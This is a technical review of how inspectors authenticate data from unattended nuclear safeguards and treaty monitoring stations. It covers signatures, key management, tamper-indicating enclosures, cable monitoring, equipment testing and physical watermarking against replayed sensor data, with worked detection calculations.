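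By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A station that signed once an hour could secretly send about 600 bytes a day, or roughly a hundred words. The usual elliptic-curve signatures also use a new secret number each time and leave similar room for hidden data. A scheme with only one valid signature for each message would close this channel, but a station could still hide information in the last digits of a noisy reading. A host seriously worried about this needs its own copy of the signal to compare.

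The nonce raises the same concern in the other direction, because the inspectorate sends this random-looking number into the station and it might contain a command. Using a public random value as the nonce largely removes the concern, since neither side chooses it.

### Keys in safeguards equipment

Signatures are only useful if the inspectorate has the right public key for each station. Sandia's work on monitors for nuclear containers shows how this can go wrong. The first model was a battery-powered seal with a loop of optical fibre that reported when anyone opened the container. Coram and colleagues describe four generations of key management for these monitors:

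| Generation | Where the keys came from | What the host could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff loaded two shared keys by hand, one for authentication and one for encryption | Steal both keys from outside the monitor and forge its messages |
| 2 | The monitor made its own signing keys; staff still loaded the encryption key | Replace the monitor's public key with its own as it crossed the host's network, if it also had the encryption key |
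| 3 | As in generation 2, but a device held by the inspectorate signed the monitor's public key before installation | Steal the encryption key and read the messages |
| 4 | As in generation 3, but the monitor and the inspectorate agreed new encryption keys over the link | Extract the private signing key from the monitor |

In the second generation, the monitor made its keys correctly and never released the private one, but the inspectorate could still have accepted the host's signatures if it had received the host's public key instead of the monitor's. Signing the monitor's key at headquarters solved that problem. The fourth generation also uses temporary keys, so someone who later steals the monitor's permanent key cannot decrypt old messages, though the thief can still forge new data. Sandia aimed to have all its monitoring devices at the fourth generation by the end of 2016.

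According to the IAEA's 2011 manual, the agency ran its own public-key infrastructure, a system for issuing and checking keys, and used commercial encryption devices to create protected connections over the internet. Staff reviewed technical data, including signs of tampering, every day, although this review could be up to three working days late. They reviewed the measurements themselves at intervals of weeks, so they would have noticed a tamper alarm much sooner than a suspicious reading.

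A station may be in service for a decade, so the inspectorate should be able to replace its cryptographic algorithms as well as its keys. Haddal and colleagues note that authorising a new device can take several years, and in 2017 they advised against SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had recently broken.

### Keys in the test-ban network

Shared keys are impractical for a test ban because it has many inspecting parties, and any state that could check the data could also forge them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Draelos, 1996) therefore recommended public-key authentication for multilateral regimes and advised using it at all critical stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reported a trial with signed data from a station that measures airborne radioactivity. The data centre could also send an authenticated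 command that made the station change its keys and return the new public key.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) described more complete arrangements. Each station generated its keys inside a security token, a small protected device, and signed its data with elliptic-curve signatures. An authority received the public key and issued a certificate linking it to the station. Both the international data centre and the national centres could fetch the certificates and check the signatures themselves. Stations authenticated all remote commands, including calibrations and requests for a blank spectrum. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reported that researchers had falsified data from other networked seismic sensors, but that the test-ban organisation sent its data over encrypted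 connections, which made alteration very difficult.

The network also kept lists showing when each certificate was valid. These lists are necessary when a key expires or someone steals it, but they do not fully prevent replay or forgery. A thief with an old key could sign new data and backdate it to when the key was valid. An outside deposit made at that time would expose the forgery because it would not contain the forged record.

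The international data centre did not use data with invalid signatures to detect events. This rule keeps false signals out, but a host could damage a true signal in transit so that the centre discards it. In a seismic network, other stations would probably still record the event. At a vault with a single neutron counter, the inspectorate should treat an invalid signature as a possible alarm and ask the station to send the record again.

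### Where a fresh signature gives no protection

A host with a copy of the private key can answer any nonce with any reading and a plausible counter and time. Pierson and Robertson call such systems brittle because they fail catastrophically once the secret is exposed. Destroying the key when someone opens the enclosure helps only if the station detects the intrusion and erases the key in time. Johnston and colleagues doubt that either is reliable. Inspectors can still check for a copied key on their next visit by comparing the station's counter and latest hash with those they have received. If the host had been using a copied key, the values would differ unless it had also rewritten the station's memory.

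A false clock matters most when the station is offline. If the inspectorate sends regular nonces, it can compare the station's time with its own at every poll. Otherwise, a host that can set the clock can change an event's recorded time to any point between the last public random value and the next deposit. With weekly deposits, the host could make a removal on Saturday night look like a declared transfer on Wednesday.

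The host can defeat the exchange without falsifying any values by relaying messages to and from the genuine sensor, which returns a valid signature, the next counter value and the right time wherever the host has put it. The inspectorate can set a time limit for replies, but signing can take much longer than a signal takes to cross the site, so only a very tight limit can reveal where the sensor is.

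The host can also feed a false signal to an uncompromised device without tampering with the keys, clock or network. A signing module in place of the control program at Natanz would have signed Stuxnet's 21-second recording repeatedly, each time with a new counter value, the correct time and whatever nonce the inspectorate had sent.

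## Protecting the sensor and what it measures

A signing module signs whatever signal reaches it, including a false one. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) examines how an inspectorate could trust unattended instruments that check spent reactor fuel before disposal. Some of these instruments measure how the fuel responds to neutrons from an external source. If someone swapped that source for a stronger or weaker one, the signed data would exactly match the detector's output, but the conclusion drawn about the fuel would be wrong.

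A host could do this by placing a photograph of a full storage rack in front of a camera, which would then take and sign a new image of the photograph. If a neutron detector is used to confirm that a canister is still in place, the host could remove the canister and leave a radiation source beside the detector. It could also feed a recorded voltage into the analogue cable, and the digitiser would convert it into new data. In all these cases, as with the false calibration at Natanz, the signature would still be valid.

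No single defence covers all of these cases:

| Defence | Picture before the camera | Source beside the detector | Recorded voltage on the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing inside the sensor housing | No protection | No protection | Leaves no analogue cable exposed |
| Tamper-indicating enclosure and seals | Protect the camera but not its view | Protect the detector but not its surroundings | Protect only the cable inside the enclosure |
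| Conduit or cable monitoring | No protection | No protection | May reveal a break or a tap |
| Careful placement | Can make the picture visible to another camera | Can leave no room for the source, or make it visible | No protection |

### Enclosures and seals

The safest arrangement puts the sensor, its electronics and the signing module in one tamper-indicating enclosure. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* says the IAEA's standard digital camera follows this design. Ordinary commercial equipment, which outside contractors can repair, can then carry and store the signed data.

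Baldwin requires the enclosure to be a continuous surface that nothing can cross without detection. Most enclosures are passive, meaning a breach leaves marks that are easy to see and hard to repair, so inspectors must visit and look at every side, including the one against the floor. If they find signs of a breach, they can no longer trust any data since the last clean inspection, even data with valid signatures, because the host may have copied the key. With visits every 90 days, the inspectorate could lose three months of evidence.

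Some enclosures have switches that detect an opening and erase the key, but Baldwin warns that most active detection of this kind is only partly effective because many attacks bypass the switches. Every connection through the enclosure is also a possible way in. If the backup battery is outside the enclosure, the host might be able to manipulate the instrument by interrupting its power.

Seals show whether anyone has opened the enclosure's door or lid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) reports that in about 2006 the IAEA used some 30,000 passive seals a year and 2,000 active ones. The most common was a metal seal that closes a loop of wire. Random scratches on its inner surface identify it, but staff have to check them at headquarters in Vienna, so a substitution can go unnoticed until the seal arrives there. Another type contains a bundle of optical fibres,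 and a blade cuts some of them at random when an inspector closes the seal. The inspector photographs the resulting pattern of light and can check the seal against the photograph on site at the next visit. Active seals record the time of each opening.

A seal on the cabinet door is no use if the host can cut through the back and repair the hole. Sandia National Laboratories considered the enclosure as important as its seal but thought enclosures still received too little attention. At the time, the IAEA had one approved design for instrument cabinets.

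Cameras are a poor substitute for an enclosure. They rarely cover every surface, and the host can block the view or turn off the lights. Breaking into an enclosure usually leaves lasting damage, but a camera has to record the intrusion as it happens. Baldwin knew of no unattended instrument that the IAEA had approved with cameras as its main protection against tampering.

### Cables to separate detectors

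Radiation detectors usually have to be some distance from their electronics. The inspectorate then has to protect the detector, the cable and the signing module separately, as Richter notes. Metal conduit can protect the cable, but Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues consider it impractical for many sites (*Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems*, 2015). Cables often run for 100 metres or more and pass through walls in hard-to-reach places, and inspectors can check the conduit only when they visit.

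Tedeschi and colleagues tested continuous electronic monitoring instead. In time-domain reflectometry, a device sends a signal down the cable and measures the echoes. A tap or splice changes the cable's electrical properties and reflects part of the signal, and the echo's delay shows how far away the tap or splice is. The device compares each scan with one made at installation, so it cannot detect tampering that was already present then.

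They attached a listening probe to a 50-metre cable at several distances. With the probe at 25 metres, single scans were too noisy to be useful, but averages of 25 scans completely separated the tapped cable from the intact one. At 37.5 metres, even averages of 200 scans could detect 95 per cent of taps only with a false alarm rate above 50 per cent. At 50 metres, the low-cost device found almost no difference between the tapped and intact cables. They had not optimised its settings, but the results give little reason to rely on it for a 100-metre cable.

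Newell (2020), in *Encryption of Signal Pulses to Replace Tamper-indicating Conduit*, warns that reflectometry can also miss short pulses that someone couples into the cable. Newell proposes a transmitter inside the sealed detector that signs and encrypts the pulses, and a receiver in the sealed cabinet that checks and recreates them. This is better in principle because it protects the signal itself, but the document is a funding proposal and reports no tests. The electronics would have to withstand radiation and preserve the exact timing of the pulses, which some instruments need for their analysis. Newell expects forged packets to fail decryption, but each packet would also need a counter or a time stamp to prevent replay.

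### Placing sensors so that substitution is visible

The layout of the site can make it harder to fool a sensor with a picture or a misplaced source. Baldwin compares instruments that enclose a fuel assembly on four sides with a fork-shaped one that does not fix the distance between fuel and detector. The enclosed design leaves less room to move the fuel or put something beside it. If it has a door, the station also needs a trustworthy signal that the door is closed.

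An inspector in the room would notice a fuel assembly that was only halfway into the instrument, but an unattended station needs a separate sensor to confirm the assembly's position. Baldwin recommends listing every assumption behind the measurement, including assumptions about what is in the water around the fuel. Dissolved boron, for example, absorbs neutrons and would lower the count.

The simplest precaution for cameras is to install two in view of each other, so that a picture placed in front of one lens appears in the other's images. A camera can also monitor the space around a radiation detector, as at Rokkasho. The interval between images must be shorter than the time the host would need to put a false object in place. Shielding with a single opening towards the canister makes a detector less sensitive to sources elsewhere.

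### Detecting intrusion by radio

Small security devices such as card readers often have a mesh of fine wires in their cases that detects damage immediately. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes a new circuit that monitors such meshes by reflectometry. Radio can cover larger, irregularly shaped enclosures. One antenna inside the case transmits to another, and the waves arrive by many reflected paths. An object that enters the case disturbs these paths and changes the received signal.

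Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a panel of 64 small reflectors to such a system. Each reflector has two states, so the panel can change how radio waves travel inside the case. They installed it in a desktop computer measuring 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres. A robot then pushed a 0.3-millimetre-thick needle two centimetres into the case at each of 250 positions.

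With a radio band 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at every position. Such a wide band can conflict with radio regulations, so they also tried a band of 20 megahertz, where the results depended on the panel's settings and on whether the computer's fan was running:

| Panel settings | Fan during test | Alarm threshold set with fan | False alarm rate | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
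| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan's effect | Off | Off | 0% | 25% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan's effect | On | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan's effect | On | On | 0% | 23% |

The panel solved most of the fan problem. The zeros are weak evidence about false alarms in service, because the experimenters set each threshold at the highest value they had measured in the intact case. The 2.4 per cent is more informative. At that rate, a station that checked itself once a minute for 90 days would raise about 3,100 false alarms in about 130,000 checks, which would make it useless if each alarm erased the signing key.

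The panel also makes the system harder to deceive. A host with an identical case could learn how a needle changes the signal and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the panel's settings are secret and keep changing, the host can cancel only the average effect. Against this attack, the system missed fewer than 10 per cent of needles at the most favourable frequencies.

The experiment used pre-drilled holes and a laboratory instrument outside the case. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues left the effects of temperature, humidity and ageing to later work. These effects matter for a station that has to run for months, so the method is not yet ready to replace physical inspection of the enclosure.

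### When the host owns the sensor

Sometimes the inspectorate receives only a copy of the signal from the host's own instrument, as it does for 80 of the vessels at Rokkasho. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, describe a junction box that copies everything on the instrument's data line, then signs and encrypts the copy for the inspectorate. The box must not delay or alter the host's signal, even if it loses power. The host can also insist on a physical bypass, so the inspectorate has to investigate any gap in the data.

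Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, report a nine-month trial at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in the United Kingdom. Two boxes copied data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale at a portal for uranium hexafluoride cylinders. The boxes recorded 698 barcode events and 663 weighings, and all the copied data matched the operator's records.

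The match shows that the boxes copied the data accurately, but both sets of data came from the operator's instruments. A falsely calibrated scale would also have produced a perfect match. The signature covers the data only from the junction box onwards. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) therefore advises placing the box as close to the sensor as possible and presents it as a supplement to independent instruments. The inspectorate also has to establish separately what the copied data mean, including the units and codes.

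### Who may open the equipment before use

The host wants to check that the inspectorate's equipment is safe and does not collect secrets, which arms-control specialists call certification. The inspectorate needs to confirm that nobody has altered the equipment, which the specialists call authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* describes how one system has to satisfy both parties. Either party could alter the equipment while examining it, so neither wants the other to have it last.

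New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces until February 2026, gave the host country considerable access to the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors had to send it 30 days before an inspection, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. When inspectors checked the equipment themselves, they mostly confirmed that the neutron detectors responded to a test source.

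### Testing equipment after the host has had it

Vavrek and colleagues propose a more demanding test based on fuzz testing, which finds faults in software by giving it random inputs. In their version, the inspectorate runs an instrument through a secret random sequence of settings before handing it over to the host. When the instrument comes back, the inspectorate repeats the sequence and compares the results with that instrument's earlier ones.

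Because of random decay, even an unaltered instrument never gives exactly the same results twice. For each setting, Vavrek and colleagues compared the two gamma-ray spectra, p and p′, over J = 1,024 energy channels:

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ).

The denominator is the variation expected from chance. The result is close to 1 if the spectra differ only by chance, and larger if the instrument has changed.

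The experiment used a sodium iodide detector and a caesium-137 source, with 100 measurements of 30 seconds in each run. To imitate a dishonest host, the researchers altered a software library that the recording program used. They left the program itself unchanged, so a check of its code would not have detected the tampering.

The first alteration duplicated 10 per cent of the gamma-ray events, but only between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due. This would have concealed the removal of 10 per cent of a warhead's nuclear material. For the test, researchers set the instrument's clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm, so about a third of the measurements fell in the inspection hour. With the alarm threshold at 2, 38 of the 100 comparisons raised an alarm, compared with none before the alteration.

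The second alteration added or removed events to bring the total close to an expected value. The test varied detector settings that affect the total, and the altered software wrongly corrected for these changes too. This time, 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded a threshold of 4. One comparison from the unaltered instrument also did, possibly because the detector had just started. The rule was to raise an alarm if any comparison exceeded the threshold, so this one would have put an honest host under suspicion.

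The thresholds were high mainly because the detector is sensitive to temperature, even though both runs were done in the same place within a few hours. By the formula, a 10 per cent increase reaches a threshold of 2 only when a measurement contains about 200,000 counts. A 1 per cent increase would need about 20 million. A more stable detector would allow a lower threshold and so detect smaller changes.

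The test can also miss altered software that acts only when it recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, because that software would behave normally with caesium. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with uranium and plutonium sources, although these are harder to handle.

Time triggers are a greater problem for an unattended station, which may have to detect a replay on any day. If the altered software acted for one unknown hour in 90 days, testing at 100 random clock settings would have less than a 5 per cent chance of hitting that hour. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 6,500 measurements, or 54 hours at 30 seconds each. The host could also restore the original software before a scheduled visit. The test is therefore more useful for portable equipment that returns to the inspectorate than for a station that stays on the host's site.

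### Random selection, joint custody and simpler hardware

If the inspectorate supplies several identical units, the host can examine the design without private access to the unit that will go into service. The host chooses some units at random to take apart and another to install. If the host supplies the equipment, the inspectorate chooses instead.

Suppose the supplier has secretly altered some of ten units, and the other party installs one and takes another apart. The supplier does best by altering five. It then has a 28 per cent chance that the installed unit is altered and the examined one is not, but a 50 per cent chance that the examination exposes it. If the other party examines three units, the supplier does best by altering two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of exposure. These figures assume that an examination always finds the alteration,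 which is optimistic for modern chips.

The chosen unit has to stay in joint custody until installation, sealed by both parties so that neither can open it alone. Storing it on the host's site gives the host time to tamper with the other party's seals. If a unit is cheap enough to use only once, the party that did not supply it can keep it afterwards and take it apart.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining the hardware separately from the firmware, the software built into it. Another approach is to make the hardware simple enough for both parties to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutron-measuring circuit built from about 500 separate analogue components, such as resistors and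 transistors, each large enough to examine by X-ray. A digital chip may contain millions of transistors too small to examine this way. Only 15 of the circuit's components handle the detector's raw signal, which might reveal secrets about a warhead, so the host can concentrate on checking those.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a component during manufacture or shipping, and that the detector, its power supply and the cables need separate checks. The circuit shows its count on a row of lights for someone to read, so an unattended station would also need a digital module to sign the count and prove when the circuit made it.

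## Adding a secret random signal to the monitored process

Even with signatures and enclosures in place, a host may find somewhere to feed in a recorded signal. One way to expose the recording is to add a small, secret random signal, called a physical watermark, to the process and check whether the readings respond. If a pump keeps the level in a tank steady, for example, the inspectorate could make small random changes to the pump's speed. The true level would rise and fall slightly in response, while a recording from last week would show the effects of last week's changes.

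The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed the method in 2009 to help operators protect their own plant from intruders. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) summarises the theory, which starts from the usual way of checking readings against a model.

### Checking readings against a model

The model describes the process in time steps, numbered k:

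xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the process, such as the levels in several tanks measured relative to their target values. The commands to the pumps and valves are uₖ, and the sensor readings are yₖ. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the commands change it, and C how the sensor readings depend on it. The random disturbances wₖ and sensor noise vₖ have zero mean and covariances W and V. With a single variable, the matrices are ordinary numbers and the covariances are variances.

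A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, begins each step with a prediction x̂ₖ calculated from earlier data. The residual is the difference between the reading and what the model predicted:

rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ.

The filter uses the residual to correct its estimate to x̄ₖ = x̂ₖ + Krₖ. The controller then sets the command uₖ = Lx̄ₖ, where L determines how strongly it pushes the process back towards its target. The next prediction is x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̄ₖ + Buₖ. The gain K depends on how far the predictions can be trusted. If P is the covariance of the prediction error once the filter has settled, then

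S = CPCᵀ + V and K = PCᵀS⁻¹,

where S is the covariance of the residuals in honest operation.

The chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals from the last T steps, each scaled by its normal size:

gₖ = Σ rᵢᵀS⁻¹rᵢ.

For genuine data from n sensors, gₖ follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of nT. The inspectorate uses this distribution to choose a threshold that gives the false alarm rate it wants, and raises an alarm when gₖ exceeds the threshold.

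### Why a recording of steady operation passes

Suppose the host replays readings from an earlier period of steady operation. When the sensors first made those readings, the filter calculated predictions x̂′ₖ from them, with ordinary residuals r′ₖ. Now it receives the same readings again but starts from a different prediction. Let dₖ = x̂ₖ − x̂′ₖ be the gap between the new prediction and the old one. Both follow the same equations with the same readings, so everything cancels except

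dₖ₊₁ = Mdₖ, where M = (A + BL)(I − KC),

and I is the identity matrix. The new residual is rₖ = r′ₖ − Cdₖ.

If M is stable (all its eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1), the gap shrinks to zero and the new residuals come to match those from the recorded period. The test then raises an alarm no more often than it would on genuine data. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves this for a broader class of controllers and concludes that the detector is useless in this case.

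If M is unstable, the gap keeps growing during the replay until the test raises an alarm. M can be unstable only in a process with several variables. With one variable, 1 − KC always lies between 0 and 1, and any controller that keeps the process stable makes the absolute value of A + BL less than 1, so M is stable too.

### What the random signal changes

The inspectorate now adds a random number eₖ to each command, so that uₖ = Lx̄ₖ + eₖ. These numbers average zero, have covariance Q and are independent from step to step. The inspectorate also enters them into the filter, so honest residuals keep their normal statistics. But replayed readings contain the response to the old random numbers e′ₖ, and the gap becomes

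dₖ₊₁ = Mdₖ + B(eₖ − e′ₖ).

Every step now adds a new mismatch. The old and new numbers are independent, so their difference has covariance 2Q. For stable M, the covariance of the gap settles at 2U, where

U = BQBᵀ + MBQBᵀMᵀ + M²BQBᵀ(M²)ᵀ + …

The gap is independent of the old residuals r′ₖ, so the two covariances add. During a replay, the average of gₖ therefore rises from nT to

nT + 2T · trace(S⁻¹CUCᵀ),

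where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

### A plant with one variable

Take A = 0.9, B = C = 1, W = V = 1 and L = −0.4. The prediction error variance has to satisfy

P = 0.81P/(P + 1) + 1,

which gives P ≈ 1.484. The residual variance is S ≈ 2.484 and the filter gain is K ≈ 0.60. Then M = 0.5 × 0.403 ≈ 0.20. Without a watermark, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step and is below 1 per cent of its original size after three steps.

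With a watermark of variance Q = 0.5,

U = 0.5/(1 − 0.20²) ≈ 0.52,

and the mean normalised squared residual rises from 1 to

1 + 2 × 0.52/2.484 ≈ 1.42.

A single reading is poor evidence of this change because squared residuals vary so much. The inspectorate has to combine many of them. The table gives the chance of an alarm during a replay when the threshold allows a false alarm rate of 1 per cent:

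| Readings combined | Chance of an alarm during replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 400 | 99.5% |

At one reading a minute, 400 readings take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A station that tested its data in separate blocks of this length would raise about three false alarms in 90 days.

The chi-squared test uses only the size of the residuals, but the inspectorate also has the random numbers it added. In honest operation, these numbers are uncorrelated with the residuals. During a replay, each residual contains −CBeₖ₋₁ because the filter predicts a response to the previous random number that the recording lacks. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses this correlation to explain how watermarking works. In the one-variable plant, the average product of the residual and the previous random number falls from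 0 to −0.5 during a replay. A test on that product needs about 160 readings to match the error rates of the chi-squared test with 400.

### What the added noise costs

A watermark makes the process less steady. In the one-variable plant, Q = 0.5 raises the variance of the state from 1.78 to 2.45, so the level in the tank would typically stray 17 per cent further from its target. The commands to the pump vary about twice as much, which could wear the pump out sooner. Control engineers usually measure performance by adding up squared deviations and squared commands, and Yaghooti and colleagues show that the increase in this sum is proportional to Q.

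A weaker signal disturbs the process less, but a replay takes longer to detect. With Q = 0.05, the level strays only about 2 per cent further than it would without a watermark. To keep the same error rates at one reading a minute, the chi-squared test then needs about 28,500 readings, or 20 days, while the correlation test needs about 1,200, or 20 hours. An inspectorate that can only use a weak signal should therefore test for correlation.

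Taking readings more often improves detection only up to a point. Yaghooti and colleagues simulated a hovering four-rotor drone and found that detection was best with a reading every 0.1 seconds. At shorter intervals, the noise in each reading masked the watermark. At longer intervals, control deteriorated and detection weakened again. Even at 0.1 seconds, the control cost was 38 per cent higher than with a reading every 0.01 seconds.

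### Faster alarms and part-time watermarks

Testing data in fixed blocks can delay detection, because a replay may begin near the end of a block. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) uses a running total instead. After each reading, the method divides the joint likelihood of the residual and the random number under replay by their joint likelihood under normal operation. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to the total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches ln N, where N is the desired average number of readings between false alarms.

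Their formula for the delay is roughly ln N divided by the average amount each replayed reading adds to the total, which is about 0.11 in the one-variable plant with Q = 0.5. At one reading a minute and one false alarm every 90 days, the delay would be about 106 readings, or an hour and three quarters. This is much better than the fixed blocks, but a host that needs only 20 minutes of false data would still usually finish before it was detected.

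Naha and colleagues tested the method on simulated plants, including a system of four connected tanks. It detected replays but took much longer when the watermark was weak. They also found that the comparison has to allow for the time a command takes to affect the sensor reading. If a change in the pump's speed affects the reading only after two steps, the residual should be compared with the random number from two steps earlier.

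A watermark can also stay off until there is some reason to suspect an attack. In *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022), the detector keeps updating the probability that an attack has begun. It switches the watermark on when this probability exceeds one threshold and raises the alarm when it exceeds a second. Because the calculation assumes a small chance of attack at every step, the probability rises when there is no evidence either way, and eventually the watermark switches on. In a simulated plant with two state variables, this reduced the added control cost by about 99 per cent compared with a permanent watermark, but detection took about 35 per cent longer on average at the same false alarm rate.

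That would appeal to a host worried about its plant. But a host that noticed the watermark starting would learn that the inspectorate was suspicious, and could go back to sending true readings before the second threshold was reached. If the inspectorate also switched the watermark on at random times, the host could infer less from its appearance.

### Plants that change or have no model

Many plants change their behaviour over time, which the standard theory does not allow for. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) rescales the residuals at each step to account for predictable changes. The paper compares this test with the standard one in 100 simulated attack-free runs of a car following a curved path. The standard test's results rose and fell with the car's movements, while the new test's results stayed level.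 The new test also quickly detected a simulated replay attack.

Their threshold allowed one false alarm every 50 seconds, or about 155,000 in 90 days. A treaty station would need a much stricter threshold and would therefore take longer to detect a replay. Their proof of detection applies only to attacks that continue indefinitely. Porter and colleagues point out that watermarking cannot detect an attack on parts of the process that do not affect the readings.

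*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) presents a way to balance detection against the loss of control performance in plants that do not fit a linear model. In its simulations, optimising the design improved detection at every noise level.

An inspectorate may not start with a good model of the host's plant. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) estimate one from the plant's responses to the watermark, and use it to keep improving both the watermark and the detector. They tested this on a simplified simulation, with 4 inputs and 10 sensors, of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. They let the watermark raise the control cost by at most 5 per cent. After about a week of simulated learning, the detector responded clearly to a one-minute replay, even though they had deliberately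 given it too simple a model.

Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the plant during the learning period, which an inspectorate cannot take for granted. If the host began replaying old data on the first day, the readings would show no response to the watermark, and the detector would be trained to treat this as normal. Inspectors would need to be present during the learning period, or at least check the estimated response against the plant's design.

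### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but in *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) also tested watermarking on a physical stepper motor, which turns in small fixed steps. Their other tests used a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller and a simulated mass on a spring. A program learned by trial and error how strong the watermark should be at each moment, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it when the readings looked suspicious. They report that this method detected attacks faster and disturbed the process less than the other watermarking methods they tried.

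This shows that the method can work on real hardware, although a small motor in the researchers' own laboratory is much easier to model and disturb than a nuclear plant. Aftabi and colleagues note that the method needs normal data from each machine to build a simulator and must be tuned for each process.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to a controller that relies on a colour and depth camera. In each trial, the attacker replaced the camera's images with those from another run that had started in a matching state. The detector missed all 30 replays without a watermark but caught 29 of 30 with one, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. This is strong evidence that the watermark made the difference, but 30 trials are too few to establish a precise detection rate. A system that catches only 83 per cent of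 replays could produce this result by luck. Matching runs are also far easier to arrange in a simulation than with physical equipment.

### When the host can see the signal

Watermarking is much better suited to an operator defending its own plant than to an inspectorate. At Natanz, the readings Stuxnet replayed from its 21-second recording would not have reflected a random signal added to the valve commands, and the mismatch could have exposed the attack. The operators would have needed to generate the signal and check the readings on equipment that Stuxnet had not infected.

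In their 2022 paper, Naha and colleagues assume that the attacker has a complete model of the plant but cannot access the control signal. A treaty host may well have both the model and access to the signal. It owns the pump and can measure the pump's speed or current draw. With a good model, it can calculate how the readings should respond to each random change and include that response in synthetic data. The watermark then prevents the host from simply replaying a recording, but not from forging data in real time. At one reading a minute, or even one a second, an ordinary computer has plenty of time for the calculation.

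Errors in the host's model could still reveal the replay. Suppose the host of the one-variable plant got the size of the response wrong by 10 per cent but everything else right. The correlation would be a tenth as strong as in a simple replay, and the inspectorate would need about 12,000 readings to detect it instead of 160, which would take more than eight days at one a minute. A host with years of operating data could probably do better than 10 per cent. It could also do without a model by applying the same random changes to a duplicate tank and sending readings from that.

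The random signal is difficult to hide from the host. Even if the inspectorate installed its own small pump in a sealed enclosure, the host could measure the flow in the pipe outside. Another approach is to add the signal to the sensor's readings and remove it after checking, which leaves the process undisturbed. Naha and colleagues noted in 2020 that this fails if the attacker can reach the readings before the signal is added. A host with access to the analogue cable could reach them at that point.

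The host also has good reasons to refuse. It would be letting a foreign inspectorate send unpredictable commands to its equipment, and would want a limiter to keep them within safe bounds. But a limiter that the host can inspect and trust gives it another place to read the signal. After any breakdown, the two sides might argue about whether the watermark caused it. The inspectorate could ease one concern by depositing a hash of the random sequence in advance and revealing the sequence later, so the host could confirm that it contained no improper commands.

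### Sites that could accept a watermark

A suitable site needs a controlled process that can tolerate small fluctuations, and a sensor reading that both responds to the watermark and matters to the agreement. Few nuclear sites meet both conditions:

| Site | Where the signal could enter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium vault with a neutron counter | Nowhere, because the host does not control the neutron emission | Unsuitable |
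| Power reactor | Control rods or coolant pumps | The host and its safety regulator would almost certainly refuse |
| Enrichment cascade | Gas feed or motor speed | The host would probably refuse, because changes in speed stress the rotors |
| Liquid storage tank with spare capacity | A circulation or transfer pump | Possible if small changes in level do not affect safety or production |
| Ventilated store for heat-producing material | Fan speed | Easiest to accept, but the air temperature would reveal only a large removal |

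The storage tank is the best candidate for a watermark, because its level directly shows how much liquid it holds. Even there, the watermark would be most useful if the inspectorate owns and seals the pump that adds the signal and the host would find the tank's response hard to model. For the vault and most other sites, an inspectorate that wants unpredictable checks needs probes that do not alter the process.

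## Sending physical challenges to a monitored site

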